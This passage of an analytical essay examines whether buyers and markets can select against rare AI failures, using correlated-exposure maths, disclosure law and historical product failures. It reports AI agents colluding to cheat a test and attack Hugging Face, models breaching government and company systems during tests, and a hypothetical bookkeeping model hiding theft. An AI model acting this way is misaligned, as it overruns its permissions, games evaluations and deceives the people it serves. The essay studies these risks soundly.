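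None of these figures is the probability that a single copy fails. Seven hundred is 58% of the agents that exchanged messages but only a few per cent of all those that OpenAI started. The agents also had a trigger in common. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

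The agents then influenced one another. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and were inclined to help the others. The earlier calculations leave out this source of correlation. If copies can communicate, a situation that arises independently for one of them can spread to hundreds. The 700 decisions to join were therefore far from independent, and one incident is too few to estimate ρ.

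METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and had no data on a small fraction of the relevant activity. A fuller investigation could change the exact counts, but it is unlikely to change the conclusion that hundreds of agents acted together.

### Fewer lessons that are easier to see

Suppose a million bookkeeping copies hide one theft in a hundred, and one hidden theft in a hundred becomes known, as in the earlier spillover example. Under independent exposure, the copies encounter 48,000 thefts in 174 days and hide about 480, of which about five become known. Under common exposure, there is a 95.3% chance that no crisis occurs in that time. Otherwise, about 10,000 copies fail at once, if the failure probability is the same in every crisis.

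Ten thousand simultaneous failures are much harder to overlook than 480 spread over half a year. A buyer with 100 copies would see an independent failure about once every ten years, but would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure during the crisis. Rival models would face the same conditions in the same week, which makes comparisons fairer. But a crisis causes plenty of damage by itself, so it may be unclear which losses the model caused.

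The Hugging Face incident supports the idea that people respond to a large event after missing smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not know how important this was. After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed some training. This was a developer's decision about a model that was never for sale, so it doesn't show how buyers would have reacted. The incident also suggests that, with better monitoring, OpenAI could have learned from the smaller events without waiting for a large one.

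Common exposure can therefore strengthen or weaken selection, depending on what limits selection. If failures are frequent but nobody sees them, as with well-hidden thefts, one visible crisis may influence more buyers than thousands of separate failures. If failures already come to light, common exposure mainly gives buyers fewer chances to compare models, so the outcome depends more on luck.

### When an event strikes most of the market

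For large losses, the share of a population that an event strikes matters as well as the average exposure. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, call this share the event's scope. If p is the yearly chance of an extreme event, s its scope (not the selection coefficient of earlier formulas), M the growth factor under ordinary conditions and E the factor for those the event strikes, long-run growth per year is

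M^(1 − p) × [(1 − s)M + sE]^p.

The table applies this formula to a model line that neither grows nor shrinks in ordinary conditions (M = 1). In every row, the average copy encounters the trigger once a decade.

| Pattern of exposure | Yearly loss if affected buyers spend 10% less | Yearly loss if affected buyers spend 90% less |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of copies every year | 1.00% | 9.0% |
| 20% of copies, one year in two | 1.01% | 9.4% |
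| 50% of copies, one year in five | 1.02% | 11.3% |
| All copies, one year in ten | 1.05% | 20.6% |

Whether copies are exposed together or independently hardly matters for small losses, in line with Van Dyken and Wade's result. For large losses, common exposure more than doubles the long-run penalty. Suppose a model that fails in this way is also cheaper, and would otherwise grow 15% a year faster than a rival that doesn't. It still gains on the rival by about 5% a year if its copies are exposed independently, but loses about 9% a year in the long run if they are exposed together.

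But a population may die out before the long-run advantage matters. Haaland and Botero simulated up to 5,000 birds nesting in reeds, where low nests are safer from predators but floods destroy them. The birds reproduced asexually, each generation lived one year, and offspring inherited their parent's nest height with rare, small mutations. In a year without floods, a nest just above flood level produced 60% as many young as one on the ground. If the birds nest once a year and floods come one year in twenty, then by the formula, ground nests do better in the long run unless a flood destroys more than 99.996% of them. When floods reached every nest, ground-nesting birds often took over during the long dry intervals, and the next flood could then wipe out the population.

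King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, calculate how large a population must be for evolution to favour preparation for a rare environment. Let N be the population size, θ the rate at which the rare environment occurs, and s the advantage of being prepared when it does. For evolution to favour preparation by a factor of at least R, sN must exceed log R and θN must exceed √R. If R = 10 and the environment occurs once in a thousand generations, the population must exceed about 3,200. They assume that the environment and the organisms each switch in one direction only, and that mutations are rare enough for one to spread or disappear before the next arrives.

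As with genetic drift, N here should be the number of competing model lines, not the number of copies. If each 174-day version counts as a generation, a million copies would give a θN of about 48,000, which meets the condition. Four lines give only about 0.2, which is too small even for R = 1. The formula is unreliable for so few competitors, and developers change their models far more often than the assumption about mutations allows. Long-run growth rates are also an imperfect guide in small populations. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* points out that they don't by themselves determine which type is more likely to survive.

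### Events after which no choice is left

Selection through the market requires buyers who can still choose a better model after a failure. Some events could do damage that no later choice would repair. In Haaland and Botero's formula, such an event strikes everyone (s = 1) and leaves nothing (E = 0), so long-run growth is zero. No buyer would be left to respond by choosing a better model.

Until such an event happens, competition can increase the damage it will do. Suppose the careful model and its cheaper rival start with half the market each, and the rival grows 15% a year faster until the event happens. If the event has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 35% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. By then the cheaper model would have about 80% of the market, so most copies would fail when the event happened. A larger fleet would increase the damage without making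 an earlier, milder version of the event more likely.

Smaller crises might give a warning if they bring out the same disposition. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called that incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". But adapting to past crises can leave a population exposed to a larger one. After 2,000 generations, Haaland and Botero raised the water level in their simulation by a quarter. The birds that had evolved to nest just above the old floods were highly vulnerable to the new ones, and little variation in nest height remained for selection to act on.

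## Whether evidence of rare events reaches buyers

A failure can influence other buyers only if they hear of it. The earlier spillover calculation assumed that one hidden theft in a hundred becomes publicly known and traced to the model, but that requires several steps. Somebody at the firm must notice that money is missing and recognise that the bookkeeping copy helped to hide the theft, rather than blame only the manager. They must then report it to somebody outside the firm, and somebody must trace the report to a particular model version. Finally, other buyers must hear of it while that version, or a successor that behaves the same way, is still on sale.

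Suppose 40% of the failures that reach each step pass it. Of 1,000 hidden thefts, firms notice 400 and recognise the model's part in 160. They report 64, somebody traces 26 of those to a version, and other buyers hear of about 10 in time. The overall chance is 0.4^5, or about 1%. Doubling the share that passes any one step doubles the final number, but improving a step has no effect if another step lets nothing through.

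The steps can also favour the worse model. Suppose Model A hides 1% of thefts and firms discover 40% of those, while Model B hides 2% but is better at it, so firms discover only 10%. If discovered cases are equally likely to get through the later steps for both models, B will have half as many known cases as A despite hiding twice as many thefts. Buyers who respond to known cases would then move from A to B.

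### What one buyer can learn alone

A buyer could avoid most of these steps by relying on its own experience, but a buyer running 100 copies would learn little in a year about which of two models fails less often. Suppose a model fails 0.001 times per copy-year, as in the earlier examples. The buyer can expect 0.1 failures a year, so its chance of a year without any is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. With a model that fails twice as often, the chance is still about 82%.

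The buyer therefore learns very little from a clean year. If it initially thought it was equally likely to have either model, it should now be about 52% confident that it has the better one. It would need nearly 30 clean years in a row to become 95% confident. A single failure in the first year is stronger evidence, but the buyer should still be only 64% confident that it has the worse model.

Buyers can tell the two models apart much more reliably if they pool their records. A hundred such buyers would have 10,000 copy-years between them after one year, and could expect 10 failures from the better model or 20 from the worse one. If they took 15 or more failures as a sign of the worse model, they would be wrong about one time in ten. A thousand buyers could expect 100 or 200 failures, and would almost never mistake one model for the other.

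This assumes that the buyers count every failure. If they notice and recognise only 16%, as in the five-step example, the thousand buyers would count about 16 failures from one model or 32 from the other, and would be wrong roughly one time in twenty. If they had to rely on the 1% that become public, they could expect to know of one failure from the first model or two from the second, too few to tell the models apart.

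### Who holds the records

Several parties hold the data needed for a pooled record. The developer processes requests that buyers send to it directly. When a buyer uses a model through a cloud platform, the platform may hold the requests instead. If the developer has published the weights, a buyer can run the model on its own machines, where the developer doesn't see the requests or the responses.

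Even a developer that kept every request would often miss a theft, because a copy that hides one produces tidy accounts, and its transcript can look like ordinary bookkeeping to anyone who doesn't know that money is missing. The firm may not discover the theft until much later. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in *Occupational Fraud 2024* that a typical fraud by an employee or manager lasted 12 months before anybody detected it. In 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms let the company keep requests and responses for up to 30 days to watch for abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. On terms like these, the developer would usually have deleted the transcripts by the time the firm discovered the theft.

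Keeping transcripts for longer would help investigators, but it would also leave a firm's payments and staff records on another company's servers. A developer could instead delete the text and keep only totals, such as the running time of each version and the number of sessions an automated grader flagged. Buyers could also pool their own totals through an insurer or a trade association. But they would have to agree on what counts as a failure, and a firm that has been robbed by its own manager may not want others to know.

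### What OpenAI publishes about people in crisis

Developers sometimes publish rates from actual use. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
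| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three rows overlap because one person can show several signs. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

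OpenAI produced these estimates by writing detailed definitions of each sign, which outside clinicians reviewed, and using a detection system to flag conversations. The company warns that when the signs are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. A system that catches most real cases will also flag some conversations by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two thirds of the reported figure for suicide. OpenAI explains this problem in a footnote but doesn't give its system's error rates.

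In the terms used for the bookkeeping example, these percentages measure how often the rare trigger occurs, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to it. For bad responses, OpenAI mostly compares its own models. It estimates that an update to GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October, reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses in actual use by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental-health problems and about 80% for emotional reliance.

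A reduction of 65% could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, about 42,000 of them would still get an unsatisfactory one at a rate of 3.5%, and about 4,200 at 0.35%. OpenAI gives absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time and its predecessor 77%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

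Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones, and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts who have the full text often disagree about what counts as a failure. A person in crisis is much less able to judge the response, and may not want to report it.

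These measurements help OpenAI improve its models, and they are better evidence than individual complaints. They are much less useful for choosing between developers, because they cover only OpenAI's models and use its own definitions. OpenAI also warns that it may change those definitions, so future figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Everyday use is unlikely to make up for the missing comparison. In a later post, OpenAI describes safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. Users' satisfaction with everyday chats would therefore give OpenAI little commercial reason to keep the feature, however much it helped in the rare conversations where such risks arise.

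### Three delayed disclosures

Three disclosures in 2026 show that developers can be slow to find and disclose what their models did, even when they have the records. All three concern training or tests rather than copies working for customers, so they don't show how often the products developers sell fail.

The first was an intrusion into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model with fewer safeguards than its products have. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the answer. It then got into non-public parts of Services Australia's Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands and retrieved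 internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The intrusion happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs, and agency staff first saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The government told the public on 24 September.

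OpenAI's first report was also incomplete. The security team wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online, the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company's chief strategy officer then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

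The second disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes tests in which Claude models had to break into simulated systems and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error involving Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests, had left a connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One was a company that happened to share the fictional target's name.

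The earliest of these incidents occurred in April. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic found all three on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. This is one of the few incident counts a developer has published with the number of runs examined. The rate still can't be treated as a failure probability, because most of those runs may never have given a model the chance to reach a real company's systems.

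Google's disclosure took longer. In May, also during tests by Irregular, its Gemini model got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using login details it found online. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, and Google confirmed them on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model.

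| Incident | Date of event | Developer finds out | Public finds out | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare service | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |

A delay of 97 days is more than half of the 174-day service life in the earlier example. If a failure is equally likely on any of those days, news that appears 97 days later will reach buyers before the version is withdrawn only 44% of the time. Late news can still help them judge the developer, and the next version if it behaves the same way.

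Most of the organisations that we know about had not noticed the intrusions. The two that Anthropic reached had not detected anything, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had missed the breach too. OpenAI and Anthropic found these incidents in reviews that they began after the attack on Hugging Face. Without such a visible event, both companies might have taken much longer to look. They also had full records of the runs, which a developer often would not have when a customer uses its model for bookkeeping.

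The incidents at Irregular also show how hard it is to decide which failures to attribute to the model. OpenAI and Meta had incidents in Irregular's tests too, and the company says that all four developers' breaches were part of one issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the breaches reveal more about how a supplier was managed than about four models escaping control. Anthropic likewise regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in the model's goals or values.

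But the models did not all behave alike in that faulty environment. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* quotes Anthropic's finding that an older model sometimes continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest one stopped. A buyer comparing versions would want to know this, but could easily miss it in a headline count of breaches.

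Such counts can also make a more open company look worse. Anthropic published its account six days after finding the incidents, while Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular informed it. A buyer reading the news in August would have counted three breaches for Anthropic and none for Google.

### What developers must report by law

As of December 2026, three laws deal most directly with incident reports from developers of the largest models. Under all three, reports go to public authorities first, and none requires an authority to pass individual reports on to buyers.

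California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

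- somebody steals, changes or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

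A copy that hides a theft from a firm's owners fits none of these descriptions, because it deceives the customer rather than the developer and injures nobody. The intrusions at Medicare and in Irregular's tests also seem to fall outside the definition, since no account of them mentions anyone being injured or the developer being deceived.

Members of the public can report incidents to the California office too, but the state's public records law does not cover the reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary will show buyers that incidents happened but not which model line was responsible, and selection between lines depends on buyers knowing this.

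From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to inform the state within 72 hours of determining that a safety incident has occurred. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive these reports and issue annual reports of its own. The final version of the law closely follows California's, so it is also unlikely to reveal much about small commercial failures.

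The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category. A very large hidden theft might count as serious harm to property, but the developer could report it only after finding out about it.

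The Act's more detailed reporting rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to a national authority, but ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. A buyer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider and the authority. If a provider finds that its system breaks the rules, it will have to correct the problem and inform buyers. This is the most direct route to buyers in any of the three laws. But the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Ordinary bookkeeping also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

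### How much goes unreported in medicine

Nobody knows what share of AI failures people report, but researchers have measured this for the side effects of medicines. They find side effects by other methods, such as following patients closely or searching hospital records, and then check how many of those cases reached the official reporting system. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported. In 19 studies of serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

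These studies cover roughly the first three of the five steps: noticing the harm, recognising its cause and reporting it. About 6% of side effects pass all three. This is close to the 64 in 1,000 in the bookkeeping example only by coincidence, but the medical evidence shows that losses this large are realistic in a field with long-established reporting systems.

*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of why doctors don't report adverse reactions. In 67% of them, the reasons included a belief that one doctor's case could add nothing to medical knowledge. Uncertainty about whether the drug had caused the reaction was equally common. A firm that finds one odd set of accounts could easily think the same way about its bookkeeping model.

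The 94% figure does not apply directly to AI. A doctor sees the patient, usually knows which drug the patient took, and rarely has a reason to hide the reaction. In the bookkeeping example, the model hides the harm and the manager who works with the model wants it hidden, so an even smaller share of cases might become known. But when users can see a failure, they can complain without an official reporting system, as GPT-4o users did about its flattery.

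Drug safety analysts also have a way to compare products when most cases go unreported and nobody knows how many people were exposed. They compare the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular reaction with the share for other drugs. If 4% of the reports about one bookkeeping model concerned hidden thefts and 2% of those about a rival did, investigators would have a reason to examine the first model more closely. The comparison would be misleading if customers of one model had just read about a hidden theft and started looking for others.

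This method works only if somebody collects reports of minor problems as well as disasters and records which product each report concerns. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medicines and lets the public search many of the reports, although it warns that they cannot show how common a reaction is. California's anonymised summaries will not allow even a rough comparison between products.

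### Public databases of AI incidents

Volunteers and international organisations have begun to collect reports of AI failures. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public and groups reports of the same event under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

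Both databases depend heavily on published reports, so most failures have to pass nearly all of the five steps before either can include them. Neither could have listed the Medicare intrusion from news coverage before September, three months after it happened. A theft that a firm dealt with privately would probably never appear. The databases mainly make known failures easier for later buyers to find.

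Incident counts based on news reports are a poor basis for comparing failure rates. A report often names a product, such as ChatGPT, without saying which version was running. It rarely says how many copies were in use, so readers can't adjust the counts for that number. The count can also depend on how an editor groups events. An editor could treat the breaches in Irregular's tests as one incident with a common cause, as four incidents, one for each developer, or as a separate incident for each organisation that a model broke into.

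The databases are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a buyer or developer had not considered. One well-described case of a copy hiding a theft would be enough for them to stage the same situation with several models, including rival models that have never appeared in the databases.

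## What buyers and developers do with the evidence

Even when a failure becomes public, buyers may decide that changing suppliers isn't worth it, and the developer may decide the same about changing the product. Earlier failures of chips, security software and robotaxis give some idea of how buyers and developers respond. In each case, the public learned what had gone wrong and which company had made the product, so concealment no longer limited selection.

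### Intel's division flaw

In 1994, computers with Intel's new Pentium processor occasionally gave wrong answers when dividing numbers. The chip used a built-in table for division, and five entries were missing. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Intel discovered the problem in its own tests that May and quietly corrected the design. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed errors in his work on prime numbers. Intel's support staff dismissed him, so he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals.

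Intel said that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days. The last row of the table applies both sets of assumptions to the roughly 5.5 million flawed computers in use.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
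| Time between errors for one user | 27,000 years | 24 days |
| Errors per day among 5.5 million users | about 0.6 | about 230,000 |

Intel assumed all numbers were equally likely. IBM's researchers objected that ordinary arithmetic produces the risky numbers more often. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets a number slightly different from 3, and that number's binary form contains the long string of ones that can trigger the flaw. They estimated one divisor in 1,000 was risky, and that one numerator in 100,000 would then cause an error, which gives one error in 100 million divisions. They also assumed that a spreadsheet performs nearly 4,700 divisions a second and that a user recalculates for 15 minutes a day.

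Intel's and IBM's error rates differ by a factor of 90, but their estimates of how much dividing people did each day differ by a factor of 4,200, which accounts for most of the dispute. IBM also made a version of the many-copies argument, pointing out that among millions of users, many would be making mistakes every day without realising it. Even on Intel's assumptions, an error would have occurred somewhere about every other day.

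Independent experts could not settle how often the Pentium bug would cause errors. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, found error rates ranging from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, depending on the application. Intel examined 510 spreadsheets from its own departments and said they confirmed its estimate. Halfhill (1995), in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug*, pointed out that a fair test would require private spreadsheets from a representative sample of companies, and the results would arrive too late to matter to most people.

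IBM acted first, halting shipments of its Pentium computers on 12 December. It said it wanted to respect its customers' trust, but it had also helped to develop a rival chip, the PowerPC. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Stops Shipping Pentium PCs* (1994) reported that many in the industry thought IBM was being opportunistic, and that no other computer maker followed it that day. Intel had been replacing chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After thousands of phone calls and pressure from computer makers, it offered free replacements to everyone on 20 December. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* reported that Intel's chief executive, Andrew Grove, apologised for having seemed "arrogant and uncaring".

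An analyst quoted in that article expected all 3 million corporate buyers and 1 million of the 5 million consumers to ask for new chips. Four months later, Hill (1995) reported in *Computers* that only 1% to 3% of consumers had done so. Corporate users were replacing chips in about a quarter of their machines, and the overall rate was below 10%. Hill concluded that Intel's attitude had bothered most owners more than the flaw had.

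Intel set aside $475 million for the flaw, about half of it for unsold chips. But according to Intel's 1994 annual report, sales of Pentium computers kept setting records throughout the December crisis. Buyers who wanted a compatible chip from another company had little choice, because Intel's competitors did not expect to ship one until 1995. The flaw did lead Intel to start publishing lists of the known errors in its chips.

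### CrowdStrike after the outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. The effects were severe because many of the machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and later sued CrowdStrike.

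Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike after the outage. Its gross retention was over 97% in the first full quarter afterwards, down less than half a percentage point, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Gross retention is the share of existing customers' recurring revenue that a company keeps, not counting anything extra they buy. CrowdStrike (2025) reported 97% again for the quarter ending in January 2025, and revenue for the full financial year rose 29% to $3.95 billion.

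The outage may have had more effect on how much customers bought. Latka, in *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year*, reports that net retention, which includes additional purchases by existing customers, fell from 119% to 112%. Existing customers were still spending more each year, but the increase shrank from 19% to 12%. The outage may explain only part of the change, because CrowdStrike also gave some customers discounts to keep them, and growth often slows as a company gets larger.

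Few buyers therefore left, even though the failure was obvious and easy to trace, but the earlier calculations for bookkeeping models mostly assumed that every affected buyer leaves. A firm may stay because replacing security software on thousands of computers is expensive and risky. A firm whose accounts depend on an AI model could face similar difficulties. But selection can also act through buyers who stay, if they expand their use of the model more slowly than they otherwise would.

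### Cruise and its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

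Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. It told the federal safety regulator that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could occur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a car that drove 50,000 miles a year would have such a crash once in 200 to 2,000 years. Cruise's fleet had driven about five million miles without human drivers, so the event was rare even for the whole fleet.

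GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service because of the crash, but GM's stated reasons were commercial, so it is hard to say how much the crash contributed to the decision.

Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand, so regulators favoured one company's cars over another's after a rare failure, without waiting for passengers to switch. But they suspended Cruise partly because of how it dealt with officials, and much of the anger at Intel was similarly about its replacement policy. Such pressure rewards companies that respond well to failures, which may not be the companies whose products fail least.

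### What decides which AI model a firm buys

Surveys of corporate buyers suggest that everyday qualities decide most purchases of AI models. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. Security here may mean keeping the buyer's data private, which has little to do with what a model does when it discovers a theft. In the same survey, 37% of firms used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Firms that already pay for several models can move work between them more easily than CrowdStrike's customers could replace their security software.

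But changing suppliers seems to be uncommon. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had not changed models and only 11% had changed suppliers. Buyers chose mainly for performance. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how the market looks, but nothing suggests this would lead it to understate switching.

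The 11% includes everyone who switched for a better or cheaper model, so at most 11% of these buyers changed suppliers because of a failure. Some buyers might have moved only part of their work, which a count of supplier changes could miss. A correction in the next version will also reach the 66% who upgraded, without their having to judge which supplier is safer.

In March 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* argued that consumers' choices favour models that are useful and sycophantic (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). It describes these pressures as relatively benign but discusses one exception, military buyers, who place an extreme value on obedience. A manager who is embezzling would also want obedience when choosing the company's bookkeeping software.

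### Revenue after the incidents of summer 2026

Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic remained high after their incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Reuters reported on 17 August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July.

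These figures are uncertain. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Reuters' report on Anthropic cited a single unnamed source. The two OpenAI figures may also be based on different definitions of revenue, which could explain part of the apparent increase of up to 75% in less than seven weeks.

The Anthropic figure is almost no help in judging buyers' reactions, because it covers the period up to a day after the disclosure. The OpenAI figures cover a more useful period, but OpenAI began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Suppose the new model alone would have raised revenue from $40 billion to $75 billion, and the incidents reduced it by $5 billion. Revenue would then be $70 billion, the same as if the model had added $30 billion and buyers had ignored the incidents.

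A model that is better at finding weaknesses in software is also more useful to a security team and more dangerous if it leaves its test environment. Greater capability can therefore raise both revenue and the severity of incidents, even if every buyer dislikes the incidents. Some contracts also won't come up for renewal for months. And because the incidents occurred in tests, buyers may have thought them irrelevant to the products they use.

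Retention would be more informative than revenue because it excludes new customers. A researcher could compare firms whose contracts ended shortly before the news with those whose contracts ended shortly after. To learn whether the incidents favoured one model line, the researcher would also need to know where the departing firms went, since rivals had incidents too.

### Blaming AI in general

People may respond to one AI system's failure by trusting all AI less. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung report 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes in public services. Participants learned that either an AI system or a person had made a mistake, for example in allocating government benefits, and then judged another system or person. They generalised more from one AI system to another than from one person to another.

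The researchers attribute this to the belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. They distinguish it from a general dislike of algorithms, because it concerns how far people generalize from one failure. The belief is largely correct for two copies of the same model. It is less reliable for models from different developers, although rival models do share some errors.

The effect on selection depends on how much of the blame spreads. Suppose two equally large model lines, A and B, have K_A and K_B known failures a year. Each known failure drives away a fraction g of the line's own buyers and a fraction τg of its rival's, where τ is between zero and one. Those who leave stop using AI for the job. For small losses, A loses g(K_A + τK_B) of its business and B loses g(K_B + τK_A). The difference between them is

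g(1 − τ)(K_A − K_B).

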